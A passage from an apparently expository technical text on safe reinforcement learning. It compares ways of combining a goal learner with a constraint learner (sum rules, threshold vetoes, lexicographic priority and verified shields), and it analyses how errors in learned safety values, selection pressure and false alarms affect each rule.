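Under the sum rule, off-policy values made the two-step corridor look safe because they were calculated as if the robot would turn back, which it did not. With a threshold veto, the robot does turn back, because driving on once inside has a constraint value of −8 and the veto removes that action. Since the constraint learner can take over at any later step, its values should reflect whether a safe way out will still exist. Off-policy values do so because they are based on the constraint learner's own best behaviour.

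The constraint value of an action is the lowest level of harm that the agent can guarantee never to exceed, whatever happens, if it takes the action now and makes the best choices later. Balogh proves that if the agent always picks an action with the lowest constraint value, no step causes more harm than the level it could guarantee at the start. This holds for any goal learner and any task reward, but it requires a correct model of what each action can lead to.

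A veto that considers only immediate harm can still allow avoidable harm. Suppose someone in Balogh's world needs water within two steps and the only water is poisoned. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, it does no harm yet, but with one step left it must either give the poisoned water or miss the deadline. If it replaces the water first, it has time to help. Across 162 starting states in two worlds, there were 144 cases of avoidable harm without a veto, 18 with a veto on immediate harm, and none with a veto that considered the future.

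Unlike the constraint learner's optimism, the goal learner's causes a problem here. If the goal learner was trained by ordinary Q-learning, it assigns a value of 9 to entering the corridor, which assumes that the robot will then drive on. The detour is worth only 7, so the robot enters, meets the veto and turns back. If that returns it to the entrance, it will keep repeating this without hitting anyone or reaching its goal.

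### A proof for zero tolerance

The strictest threshold permits only actions from which the agent can avoid all future harm. Let $R_c$ be the constraint learner's reward, which is 0 or negative, and let $Q_c$ be its value when it assumes its own best later behaviour:

$$Q_c(s,a)=E\big[R_c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, these values are exact, and the starting state has at least one action with $Q_c=0$. The agent may take any such action. Neither term in the brackets can be positive, so their average is zero only if both are zero for every possible outcome. The step therefore causes no harm, and every possible next state also has an action with $Q_c=0$. The same reasoning applies to every later state, so the agent never causes harm and never needs the fallback, however much the goal learner would gain from a violation.

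The proof depends on three conditions that a real system may not meet. The agent must start in a state that has a safe way out, because the veto can't create one. The values must be exact, because a learner that rounds a one-in-a-million risk to zero will permit the action. The values must also be off-policy, because a Sarsa learner that accounts for exploratory moves may give a negative value to every action near a hazard, and the veto would then block them all.

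Zero tolerance is also too strict for many tasks. The robot's detour has a constraint value of −1, so the robot would have to wait. Because almost any movement near people carries some risk, designers allow a little.

### How a small tolerance leaks

Suppose a collision counts as −1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting. Passing close to a person carries a 1 per cent risk of a collision, after which the robot could stop safely. The constraint value is then −0.01, and a limit of −0.01 permits the action. If the goal learner passes someone this closely at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one collision is

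$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Every constraint value in this example is correct about what would happen if the constraint learner took over after the current step. But it doesn't take over, because at the next step another close pass is also within the limit. A priority rule with a slack of 0.01 has the same problem.

A designer who knows the length of the run can divide the tolerated risk among the steps. To keep the total within 5 per cent over 100 steps, each step may add at most 0.05 per cent. As runs get longer, the limit per step approaches zero. The agent can instead track how much of the tolerated risk remains, as in the method Wachi and colleagues describe for energy and other totals.

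Learning the constraint values on-policy doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the agent always passes closely, the learner gives a close pass a value of about −0.63, and the veto removes that action. The agent then keeps its distance, so a single close pass is again worth −0.01 and the veto permits it. This cycle repeats unless the state includes the remaining time or the remaining budget.

### Ranking several objectives

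*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends the priority rule to any number of objectives. "Lexicographic" means ordered as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The arbiter starts with all actions and keeps those within τ of the best value for the most important objective. From these, it keeps the actions within τ of the best remaining value for the next objective, and so on. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random.

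This order of steps guarantees that at least one action remains. If a designer instead compared every action with the action ranked highest overall under each constraint, and kept only those that passed every test, two constraints with different top-ranked actions could rule out every action.

The learners can use Sarsa or a version of Q-learning with a restricted maximum, so that they look ahead only to actions that pass the filters of all higher-priority objectives. This removes the goal learner's mistake in the corridor. Inside the corridor, only turning back passes the filters, so entering is no longer worth 9 and the robot prefers the detour if the slack permits it.

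Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that is best for the top objective and, among all such policies, best for the next one. The proof has five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The agent tries each action in each state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.
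- The slack is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in a state.

The final condition makes this a theorem about strict priority. The slack can absorb small estimation errors, but it must be too small to allow an action that is truly more harmful than another. For the robot, the constraint values of the detour and waiting differ by 1, so a slack of 1 is too large. Taken literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, although a constraint learner will often give several harmless actions a value of zero. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong and acknowledge that a designer generally can't know the permitted range in advance.

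They have a weaker result for any slack τ. In the long run, the policy's total value for the top objective falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ). With a slack of 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent may cause up to 10 units more harm than necessary, which is worse than the shortcut's 8. As before, small concessions at each step can add up to a large one over a run.

If the designer doesn't know the scale of the values, Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the slack as a proportion of the best available value. For a constraint learner, this oddly gives no slack when a harmless action exists, because the best value is then zero, and a large slack when every action is dangerous. The robot could not take a slightly risky detour on a quiet day but would have a lot of freedom in an emergency.

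### Tests with a cart, a grid and a junction

Skalse and colleagues tested neural-network versions of the method in three environments. Their agents had to minimise a safety cost first and then maximise reward. The rival algorithms maximised reward subject to various numerical limits. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times in each environment.

In CartSafe, an agent moves a cart to raise a pole and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. Of the safer agents, the version that chooses actions from Q-values earned the most reward, about as much as agents trained without a constraint. Two versions that adjust a policy directly reduced the cost more aggressively but earned less reward.

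GridNav is a large grid with a goal and unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent on one step in ten. The Q-value version was the safest agent here but earned no reward. Near an unsafe square, every move towards the goal may carry slightly more risk than moving away, which is also why strict priority makes our robot wait. The two policy-based versions were about as safe as two of the competing methods and earned more reward than any other constrained method.

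The third environment was a junction with dense traffic, where a car received a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. No algorithm reduced the cost much below a random agent's, though they did learn to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their method fails gracefully here because it still improves the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is a poor way for a safety constraint to fail, since a car that crashes as often as a random driver should stop. A threshold veto with a suitable fallback could make it stop if the constraint values reflected the danger.

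The method doesn't guarantee safety during training either, because its exploratory moves bypass the filter. But the designer doesn't have to know what level of safety is achievable. A threshold can be set so high that no actions are permitted, or so low that avoidable harm is accepted. A priority rule is instead designed to find the lowest level of harm the environment allows.

### Removing actions before adding values

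A veto can also take the form of a sum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* defines an indicator $c_i(s,a)$ for each higher-priority task *i*. It equals 1 if the action is within a set slack of the best action for that task, and 0 otherwise. The arbiter then uses

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a)$$

where $Q_n$ is the value for the lowest-priority task. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a permitted action keeps its goal value. The logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so no goal value can save a forbidden action.

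This infinite penalty applies only to actions outside the slack, so the arbiter can still compare the remaining actions when they all carry some risk, which it couldn't do with an infinite penalty on harm itself. The designer has to choose the slack by hand, on the scale of the learned Q-values. The paper recommends checking those values in important states and choosing a slack that excludes unwanted actions.

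The method handles continuous actions, such as a robot's joint speeds, where an arbiter can't list every option. It samples candidate actions from the policies it has learned for the higher-priority tasks, discards those outside the slack, and chooses among the rest with probabilities that rise with the goal value.

In a navigation test, the agent had to reach the top of a map without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The researchers first combined separately trained goal and safety learners without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but from some starting points it drove into the hollow and got stuck, because the goal learner still rated actions as if the agent could drive straight through. The researchers then retrained the goal learner on stored data from its earlier training, allowing only the permitted actions. The agent learned to drive out of the hollow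 and around the obstacle, and did about as well as a path-planning program.

The researchers also compared the prioritised agent with several other methods that started from a nearly perfect avoidance policy. Only the prioritised agent kept its collisions at zero while learning to navigate. It received less navigation reward than some of the others, which saved time by driving through the obstacle. In a simulated robot-arm task with a nine-dimensional action space, the prioritised agent moved around a forbidden area, while an agent that added the learners' values moved through it.

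In the paper's training procedure, the agent learns the top-priority task first and without restrictions, and lower-priority tasks don't affect that learning. The avoidance values therefore describe what the avoidance learner can achieve on its own, and only the goal learner adapts to the arbiter. This fits the case for off-policy constraint values, although the paper's theory appears to contradict it. Under that theory, learners should learn their values on-policy for the arbiter to avoid the illusion of control.

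### Permission instead of a penalty

Balogh asks which adjustments to the goal values keep every choice within the permitted set. A fixed penalty on forbidden actions works only if the goal values are bounded. If they lie between −*M* and *M*, the penalty must exceed 2*M*, because a forbidden action may be worth *M* when the best permitted one is worth −*M*. Without a bound, a large enough goal value can outweigh any fixed penalty. In Balogh's water world, where helping is worth 3, a penalty of 1,000 fails once the agent's own task is worth more than 1,003.

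Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small factor also fails if the reward is large enough. With a factor of 0.5, a one-off reward of more than 36 makes the agent choose harm in this world. With a factor of one in a million, the reward has to exceed about 34 million. If goal values are unbounded and the adjustment leaves permitted actions unchanged, the only adjustment that always works is setting the value of forbidden actions to minus infinity, which is a veto.

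A penalty for crossing a limit can still be much smaller than a penalty in proportion to harm. In the earlier example of a manoeuvre with one extra collision per thousand uses, the goal values lay between 0 and 10, and the sum rule needed a weight of 10,000 on harm. An arbiter that had already classified the manoeuvre as forbidden could exclude it by subtracting anything more than 10, because the penalty would then only have to exceed the range of the goal values.

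Balogh also gives a finite alternative, in which the arbiter uses an S-shaped curve to map all goal values into the range from 0 to 1, then adds 1 to the value of every permitted action. Every permitted action then ranks above every forbidden one, and the goal learner's order within each group stays the same. But this works only if the agent always takes the top-ranked action. Many agents choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each action's value. Choosing between a permitted action valued at 1.5 and a forbidden one valued at 0.5, such an agent picks the forbidden one 27 per cent of the time. If the forbidden action's value were minus infinity, the probability would be zero.

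### Learned values as constraints on a controller

Robots with continuous controls can use learned values in another way. Tahmid and Notomista (2025), in *Value Iteration for Learning Concurrently Executable Robotic Control Tasks*, train a function $J_i$ for each task that estimates the remaining cost, with zero meaning that the task is complete. At each moment, a controller chooses the smallest control input *u*, for instance a set of velocities, that makes all these costs fall fast enough:

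$$\min_{u,\delta}\;\|u\|^2+\kappa\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot J_i(x,u)\le-\sigma_i(x)+\delta_i\;\text{ for every task } i$$

Here $\dot J_i$ is the rate at which the cost changes in state *x*, and $\sigma_i$ is the required rate of decrease. The slack $\delta_i$ lets a task fall short of that rate, and κ sets how strongly the controller avoids using slack. Further conditions allow less slack for more important tasks. Since even the most important task can have some slack, the constraint isn't a strict veto.

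Two tasks conflict when every input that lowers one task's cost raises the other's. If a forbidden square lies between a robot and its destination, the goal learner's cost falls only when the robot drives towards the square. Tahmid and Notomista therefore train the tasks in order of importance. Each new task's cost includes a penalty for inputs that would change the remaining cost of a more important task, so the goal learner finds a route around the square.

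In one test, three simulated robots had to form a triangle while keeping out of a square. With ordinary training, they succeeded from 40 per cent of 50 starting positions in one trial and 34 per cent in another. With the new method, they succeeded from 74 and 92 per cent. A harder test had three forbidden squares and a destination for one robot. The success rates were 16 to 24 per cent when both lower-priority tasks had ordinary training and 54 to 82 per cent when both used the new method. A run counted as a success only if every task succeeded, so these rates don't show how often a robot entered a forbidden square.

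A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Optimization-Based Concurrent Execution* (Tahmid and Notomista, 2025), examines when such a controller can make progress on every task at once. It analyzes regions that the robot can stay inside. The tasks are compatible everywhere in such a region only if it contains a resting state in which all of them are complete, and the robot can reach such a state without any task's remaining cost rising above its starting level. A robot that must back away from its destination to get around an obstacle fails this test if backing away raises the learned remaining cost of reaching the goal above that level.

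Conversely, if the tasks share such a resting state, they are compatible near it, provided the learned functions are smooth and the robot's controls can move it in every direction of its state space. Both papers assume that actions have predictable outcomes. A designer can use these conditions to find out that two learners will conflict, which can be easy to miss when looking only at each learner's own performance.

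### Learned vetoes and verified shields

Every veto so far relies on values that a learner may get wrong, whereas a verified shield gets its list of safe actions from a model of the environment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a shield to use that list. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Action replacement substitutes a safe action if the agent chooses an unsafe one, and action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

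If a mask removes the shortcut, our robot takes the detour. With replacement, the robot may wait if waiting is the fallback, even though a better safe action is available. But masking requires the shield to check every action, while the other methods only need to find one safe action. Jin and colleagues report that replacement is often the easiest method to build and did best in a recent benchmark.

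The shield's guarantee has the same structure as the proof for zero tolerance, with sets of states in place of values. The designer supplies a safety controller and the set of states in which it can keep the agent safe. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state belongs to that set, so an agent that starts inside the set never leaves it. Because the shield ignores probabilities, it blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster just as it blocks one that is likely to end in disaster.

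Verification's guarantee covers states the agent has never visited and can apply from the first step of training, whereas a learned veto usually needs real or simulated accidents to learn from before it can predict them. A shield also stays the same when the goal learner changes. But verification requires a model that includes every relevant way the environment can behave, and it may be impossible to write one for a large or unfamiliar environment. A shield built from a cautious model can also block most useful actions.

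Even a correct shield can perform badly if it intervenes only at the last moment. The agent may move back and forth at the edge of the safe region or get stuck, like the robot at the corridor. Jin and colleagues' program therefore looks several steps ahead. If the agent's current policy would trigger the shield, the program simulates how the shielded agent would behave and updates a temporary copy of the goal values for nearby states. In their gridworld tests, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best route. The shield still checks the action the agent finally takes.

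The case for a learned veto is strongest where people can recognise harm but can't write down the rules that produce it. A network can in principle learn from camera images or human judgements, and it can decide quickly without searching through a model at every step. Balogh compared learned vetoes with an exact shield in the water world and in a second world, where the agent had to answer people without using a harmful word. The learned vetoes led to the same action as the shield in all 486 combinations of network and starting state.

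However, the exact models had supplied the correct answer for every type of situation during training. The result therefore shows that a network can store a shield's decisions, but not whether it could have learned them from experience. Balogh's guarantees also hold only for the declared world. In a four-person world where two people could ask for water at once, the old ratings permitted 96 state-action combinations that were unsafe under the new rules. A verified shield built for the old world would have the same gap.

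Some methods lie between the two, such as the shields Jin and colleagues describe, which use a learned model to simulate possible futures and step in when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. These shields need no hand-written model, but their guarantees are probabilistic. Even if every step stays within its risk limit, the risk can add up over a long run, as it can with a learned veto. A designer can also combine a verified shield for hazards with well-understood physics, such as the robot's braking distance, with a learned veto for hazards that are harder to specify, such as frightening a pedestrian.

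## How wrong constraint values defeat each rule

So far, the robot has chosen using correct constraint values. Suppose the constraint learner rates the shortcut at −1.5 instead of its true value, −8, and all other values stay correct. The limit for the threshold veto is still −2, and the ranges for the rescaled minimum are still 2 to 10 and −8 to 0.

| Rule | Choice with correct values | Choice with the error | Overestimate that lets the shortcut win |
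|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Detour | Shortcut (8.5 against 6 for the detour) | more than 4 |
| Worst loss | Detour | Shortcut (largest loss 1.5 against 3) | more than 5 |
| Minimum on fixed ranges | Detour | Shortcut (0.81 against 0.63) | more than 5 |
| Threshold veto, limit −2 | Detour | Shortcut | 6 or more |
| Priority with slack 1 | Detour | Detour | 7 or more |
| Strict priority | Wait | Wait | 8 |
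| Minimum of raw values | Wait | Wait | 8 |

The raw minimum and strict priority avoid the shortcut only because they ignore the goal, so they would also make the robot wait if the shortcut's true value were −0.1. If the constraint learner gave the shortcut a value of 0, the shortcut would tie with waiting, and the goal values would break the tie in favour of the shortcut.

Priority with slack 1 is the only rule that still gets the robot to its destination safely, because the shortcut's value of −1.5 is more than 1 below the value of waiting. But this rule also depends on the estimate for waiting, the safest action. If the constraint learner estimated waiting at −0.6 instead of 0, the cutoff would drop to −1.6 and the robot would take the shortcut.

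As the goal values grow, smaller errors in the constraint values defeat the sum and worst-loss rules. If the goal values double, the robot takes the shortcut after an overestimate of just over 1 under the sum rule and just over 2 under the worst-loss rule. Under the threshold veto, it still avoids the shortcut if the overestimate is below 6.

### The margin condition

Let $Q_c$ be an action's true constraint value, *e* the error in the estimate and *L* the limit. A threshold veto admits the action if $Q_c+e\ge L$. A harmful action, with $Q_c$ below *L*, therefore gets through only if *e* is at least $L-Q_c$. An acceptable action fails the test only if the estimate is too low by more than $Q_c-L$. The decision is right whenever

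$$|e|\;<\;|Q_c-L|$$

The right-hand side is the action's margin. With a limit of −2, the margin is 6 for the shortcut, 2 for waiting and 1 for the detour, so the detour, which the robot should take, has the smallest margin. A small error matters for an action close to the limit, but a learner can be far off about an obviously dangerous action without doing any damage. The learner's average error is therefore a poor measure of how well the veto works.

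A priority rule compares two estimates, and their errors can add up. If no estimate is off by more than *E*, the estimated gap between an action and the safest one can be off by as much as 2*E*. The rule is sure to classify the action correctly only if the true gap differs from the slack by more than 2*E*.

A designer who knows that no value is too high by more than *E* can raise the limit from *L* to *L* + *E*, so that every action that passes has a true value of at least *L*. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for neural networks that estimate how close a system will come to failure. The correct values satisfy an equation that describes how they change over time. If a network violates this equation in the unsafe direction by at most δ everywhere, its values are at most δ*T* too high over a time horizon *T*, so a small local error can become large over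 a long horizon. Raising the limit by δ*T* restores the guarantee.

It is difficult to show that δ holds everywhere because, as Givens and colleagues point out, a finite number of test points gives only a probabilistic estimate of it. The higher limit also rules out the detour, since *E* = 1.5 raises the robot's limit from −2 to −0.5.

### How the goal learner finds the errors

After a veto, the arbiter takes the most rewarding action remaining. Harmful actions are often rewarding, since the learners would otherwise not conflict. So if a harmful action is not vetoed, the agent will probably execute it.

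Suppose a state offers 20 harmful actions, and the veto wrongly admits each with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

If a veto is right about 98 per cent of harmful actions and its errors are independent, it will miss at least one harmful action in about a third of states that have 20 of them, and in 87 per cent of states that have 100. Real errors are rarely independent, because one network rates all the actions and tends to give similar ratings to similar actions. In the extreme case, the veto misses either all 20 harmful actions or none, and the probability that it misses any falls to 2 per cent. If the agent returns to a state where the veto fails, the veto may allow the same harmful actions each time.

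The sum rule has the same weakness. Suppose the robot has 20 variants of the shortcut, each with a goal value of 10 and a true constraint value of −8. The errors in the estimated constraint values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Any given variant beats the detour in only 2.3 per cent of cases, but at least one of the 20 does so in 37 per cent. Although the errors average zero across the actions, the arbiter favours actions whose constraint values are overestimated.

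Even a veto that works well steers the agent towards actions with small safety margins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a navigation task in which an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. The best actions for the task are usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in the constraint value can admit an unsafe action.

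However, selection does not always make things worse. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots on a fixed set of recorded data. At each step, one network proposes several candidate actions, and a hazard critic, serving as the constraint learner, estimates the worst future violation after each. The arbiter then applies a threshold veto and falls back on the least hazardous candidate if none passes.

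The researchers tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate actions on five tasks. Violations were no higher with 64 candidates than with one in any task, although they should have been if the search for reward mainly found the critic's errors. In a hopping task, violations fell from 40% of the permitted amount with one candidate to zero with 16 or 64. In a walking task, they fell from 50% with one candidate to 31% with 64, and in the other three tasks they were always zero. A likely reason is that the candidates resemble the recorded actions, for which the critic has training data. More candidates also make it likelier that at least one is safe. An arbiter that searches through all possible actions has less protection against the critic's errors.

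### How often learned critics misjudge actions

Keswani and colleagues also compared the critic's ratings of executed actions with what happened next. They counted a step as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the run.

| Task | Unsafe steps rated safe | Safe steps rated unsafe | Steps rated safe that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
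| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| SwimmerVelocity | no violations | 20.3% | 100% |
| AntVelocity | no violations | 9.2% | 100% |

The trained agents still met the benchmark's safety standard on every task, because the standard limits only the average cost per run. An agent can meet it even if its critic misses a quarter of the unsafe steps.

These figures depend on more than the critic. A step counts as unsafe even if the violation results from a bad action many steps later. The arbiter executes an action rated unsafe only if the critic has rejected every candidate. At about three-quarters of the unsafe steps in DroneRun, the critic had therefore rejected every candidate, and at some of these steps it may already have been too late to avoid a violation.

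In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) found with simulated robot arms that recognising danger is also easier than choosing a safe action. Large neural networks controlled the arms by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Bolla trained six critics on 46,202 decisions, each with 16 candidate movements that a simulator had labelled safe or unsafe. A good critic gives unsafe cases higher danger scores than safe ones. Guessing would correctly order a random pair of one unsafe and one safe case half the time.

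Across all decisions, the five critics that received information about the candidate movement correctly ordered 78 to 86 per cent of pairs containing one safe and one unsafe movement. The sixth critic received only the state and also reached 86 per cent. When both movements came from the same decision, the five critics ordered only 55 to 56 per cent of pairs correctly. They had mostly learned how dangerous the situation was, and only 1,641 of the training decisions offered both safe and unsafe candidates.

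An arbiter needs to compare actions within one state. If a critic gives every action in a state the same value, its ratings cannot affect the choice under the sum or worst-loss rule, a priority rule keeps every action, and a threshold veto either admits them all or removes them all. Bolla's critics were slightly more informative than that. Where the default movement was unsafe and the candidates included both safe and unsafe movements, the best critic picked a safe one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a random choice. The training data came from one controller, so a broader set of examples might give better results.

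### Errors from the learning rule

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) identifies the maximisation step in Q-learning's update as a cause of overestimated Q-values. Suppose two next actions both have a true value of −1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The higher estimate is −0.5 in three cases out of four and −1.5 in the fourth, averaging −0.75. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is almost always −0.5. Later updates carry this error back to earlier states.

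A constraint learner that overestimates its values predicts too little harm. This bias occurs even if the learner fully controls the agent, so it is in addition to any error from the illusion of control. Li and colleagues consider navigation tasks with rare safety costs and rare rewards particularly sensitive to Q-value errors.

Rare disasters cause a different problem, because a correct average can hide them. *Learning to avoid risky actions* (Malfaz and Salichs, 2011) describes an agent that looks for food, water and medicine in a virtual world. The agent can also drink an elixir that relieves hunger, thirst and weakness together 95 per cent of the time, but is poisonous the other 5 per cent and raises each of the three by 4 units. In the paper's single reported trial, an agent using ordinary Q-learning kept choosing the elixir when hungry or thirsty, despite repeated poisonings.

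That agent had only one reward signal, but a separate constraint learner might not have stopped it. The expected immediate harm is 5 per cent of 12 units, or 0.6, which would pass a limit of −2. If the designer wants to limit the probability or the severity of poisoning, even an accurate learner is estimating the wrong quantity.

Rare harm is also hard to estimate from experience. Suppose an action causes an accident worth −800 once in a hundred uses, so its true value is −8. After 50 uses, there is a 61 per cent chance that no accident has occurred and the learner still rates the action at 0. With a fixed learning rate of α = 0.1, an accident lowers the estimate from 0 to −80, but 36 harmless uses bring it back above the limit of −2. If the agent keeps using the action, the estimate averages −8 but is above the limit about two-thirds of the time.

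Discounting reduces the weight of distant harm. With γ = 0.9, a certain harm of 8 that arrives 14 steps later has a present value of −1.8, so a threshold of −2 admits the action that leads to it. This does no damage if the robot can still turn back when the harm is closer, but the veto comes too late if the harm is unavoidable by then, as when a heavy vehicle has started down an icy slope.

The hazard critic of Keswani and colleagues approaches the correct values only as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and they used 0.99. They score a safe state as −1 and a violation as 25, so under their update rule, a violation that is certain to occur *n* steps ahead has a value of 26γⁿ − 1. The critic rates it as unsafe while this value is positive, which holds for up to 324 steps. Each of the 20 DroneRun test runs lasted only 200 steps, so discounting alone cannot explain why the critic missed such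 a violation there.

A designer can instead train a critic to predict safety over a fixed number of steps. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, do this for a four-legged robot, which may fall several steps after slightly scuffing a foot. They give distant failures less weight in training because those labels are less reliable, but this can make the critic too optimistic. If a state leads to a fall in half of all runs and those falls get half the normal weight, the critic learns a risk of one-third. They counteract such errors by combining several critics cautiously. They also found that longer horizons catch more delayed failures but make the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

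### Errors near the boundary

A neural network estimates values for states outside its training data by generalising from the states in it. This works best where values change gradually, but safety values can change abruptly. The value may be 0 one step before a car's last chance to brake and −8 one step later. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that safety values over an unlimited time may not be continuous. In its example of a car on a track, the safe region shrinks as the car speeds up, so a network must learn a different boundary for every speed.

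A network may smooth the sudden drop into a slope. If the slope runs from 0 to −8 over the first metre of the dangerous region, the veto with a limit of −2 admits the first 25 centimetres. A goal learner that prefers to cut the corner will use this strip. If the slope lies on the safe side, the veto blocks part of the safe region instead.

Ordinary training does not favour cautious errors over unsafe ones. Givens and colleagues observe that DeepReach, a common method, penalises values that are too high and too low equally, so it can classify unsafe states as safe as often as the reverse. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) describes the same weakness in a single network that has to cover many arrangements of obstacles. In rare arrangements, the network can classify unsafe states as safe without warning.

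Keswani and colleagues measured one symptom of such errors, contradictions between two networks' ratings. In fewer than 5 per cent of cases in the AntVelocity training data, one network rated a state as unsafe whatever the agent did, while another rated the recorded action in that state as safe. Leaving these cases out of training made little difference to the results.

The training data also affect where a critic is accurate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose safety policy may never grasp a bag. A critic trained only on that policy's actions has little data for estimating what happens when a task policy drags the bag along a table.

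### Information the constraint learner lacks

Suppose the constraint learner cannot sense whether people are in the corridor. The shortcut has a value of −8 when people are there and 0 when the corridor is empty. If the corridor is occupied a fifth of the time, the learner settles on −1.6 for both cases, as Humphrys's smoke-detecting learner averaged over situations it could not tell apart. A veto with a limit of −2 then permits the shortcut even when people are there, and more training data will not help.

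Incorrect object positions can have a similar effect. Bolla built a filter that simulated a robot arm's planned movement and, if it was unsafe, looked for a safer one. One constraint was that the arm could not push other objects more than 5 millimetres. With exact object positions, the filter always found a safe candidate when there was one. Bolla then shifted the positions by a median of 2.35 millimetres. The filter was still good at recognising unsafe movements, but it chose a safe replacement in only 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for a random choice.

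When the filter controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 per cent of the safety gain in one set of tasks and 34 per cent in another, although the second result was less certain. Occasional large errors also mattered. A program that read the positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for the objects the arm was supposed to leave alone, but one reading in ten was off by more than 3.4 millimetres. With these readings, the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than it did with artificial errors that had a similar median but no such extremes. This fits the margin condition, under which the size of each individual error determines whether an action gets through.

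### A constraint signal that measures the wrong thing

A constraint learner can also predict its own signal perfectly and still be wrong about harm. If the robot's collision signal comes only from its front bumper, brushing against people with its side doesn't register. The shortcut may then have a constraint value of 0, in which case every rule in the table above selects the shortcut, including strict priority and the raw minimum. Further training improves the estimate of the wrong quantity. The scale of the signal can also be wrong, as in the gridworlds where Smith and colleagues shrank the penalties but not the threshold.

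A faulty signal can disable a constraint, as happened with Bolla's camera program. The program's errors were larger for the objects that the arm had to handle. In 25 per cent of decisions, its readings made it seem that a constraint had already been violated. The filter then could not detect a new violation, so it did not intervene. A designer who only counts interventions could mistake their absence for safe behaviour.

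### The cost of false alarms

The opposite error is to rate an acceptable action as too harmful. Suppose the constraint learner rates the detour at −2.5 instead of −1, and all other values are correct. The sum rule still takes the detour, with a total of 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 against 2 for each of the other actions. The worst-loss rule and the minimum on fixed ranges also take it. But the threshold veto and the priority rule with slack 1 both remove the detour, and the robot waits, because neither rule lets a large gain for the goal make up for a small error in the constraint value.

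In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, false alarms occurred at 9 to 32 per cent of safe steps. At each of these steps, the critic rejected all 16 candidates, so the arbiter took the one rated least hazardous, regardless of reward. If the critic judged each candidate independently, it would have to reject 86 to 93 per cent of them to produce these rates. It probably rejected similar candidates together, or gave much the same rating to every action in a state, as Bolla's critics did. Extra candidates offer little protection against that kind of error.

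The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. When no action passes, an agent that can only stop will freeze, while one that has a useful evasive movement may only lose time. Bolla tested a version of the filter that did not compare the candidates. Whenever the planned movement was unsafe, it checked two short lifting movements and used one if it was safer. Its safety rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's in one set of tasks and 3.5 in another. In the second set, the share of completed tasks fell by 7 percentage points, compared with 5 for the full filter. Both versions used an exact simulator, so prediction errors did not cause these drops in completion.

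False alarms can also far outnumber justified ones when harm is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a critic rejects 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It blocks 9 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones. More than 99 per cent of its vetoes are unnecessary, which gives someone watching the robot a strong reason to loosen the limit.

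*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent that switches from a goal policy to a pretrained safety policy when it detects danger. Its mistakes ranged from none in three training runs with one safety policy to more than 25 with the worst one. In a pole-balancing task, all the mistakes happened after the agent had switched, which suggests that it switched too late or that the safety policy had little training in those states. Lower thresholds would have made the agent switch earlier, but the researchers chose not to lower them because the agent would have explored less of the environment.

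Loosening a limit to allow one action also affects others. To let the robot take a detour rated at −2.5, a designer might lower the limit from −2 to −3. This shrinks the shortcut's margin from 6 to 5, and the margin of every other harmful action with a true value below −3 also shrinks by 1. Actions with true values between −3 and −2 now pass even if the constraint learner rates them correctly, and the goal learner can exploit the looser limit in every state.

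## What the learners learn when they are overruled

The errors described so far did not change while the robot acted. If the agent keeps learning, the arbiter also affects the learners' later estimates, because it determines which actions the robot takes and which outcomes the robot observes. If the arbiter replaces the shortcut with waiting, the goal learner receives a reward for an action it did not propose, and the constraint learner learns nothing new about the shortcut.

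### When the executed action differs from the policy

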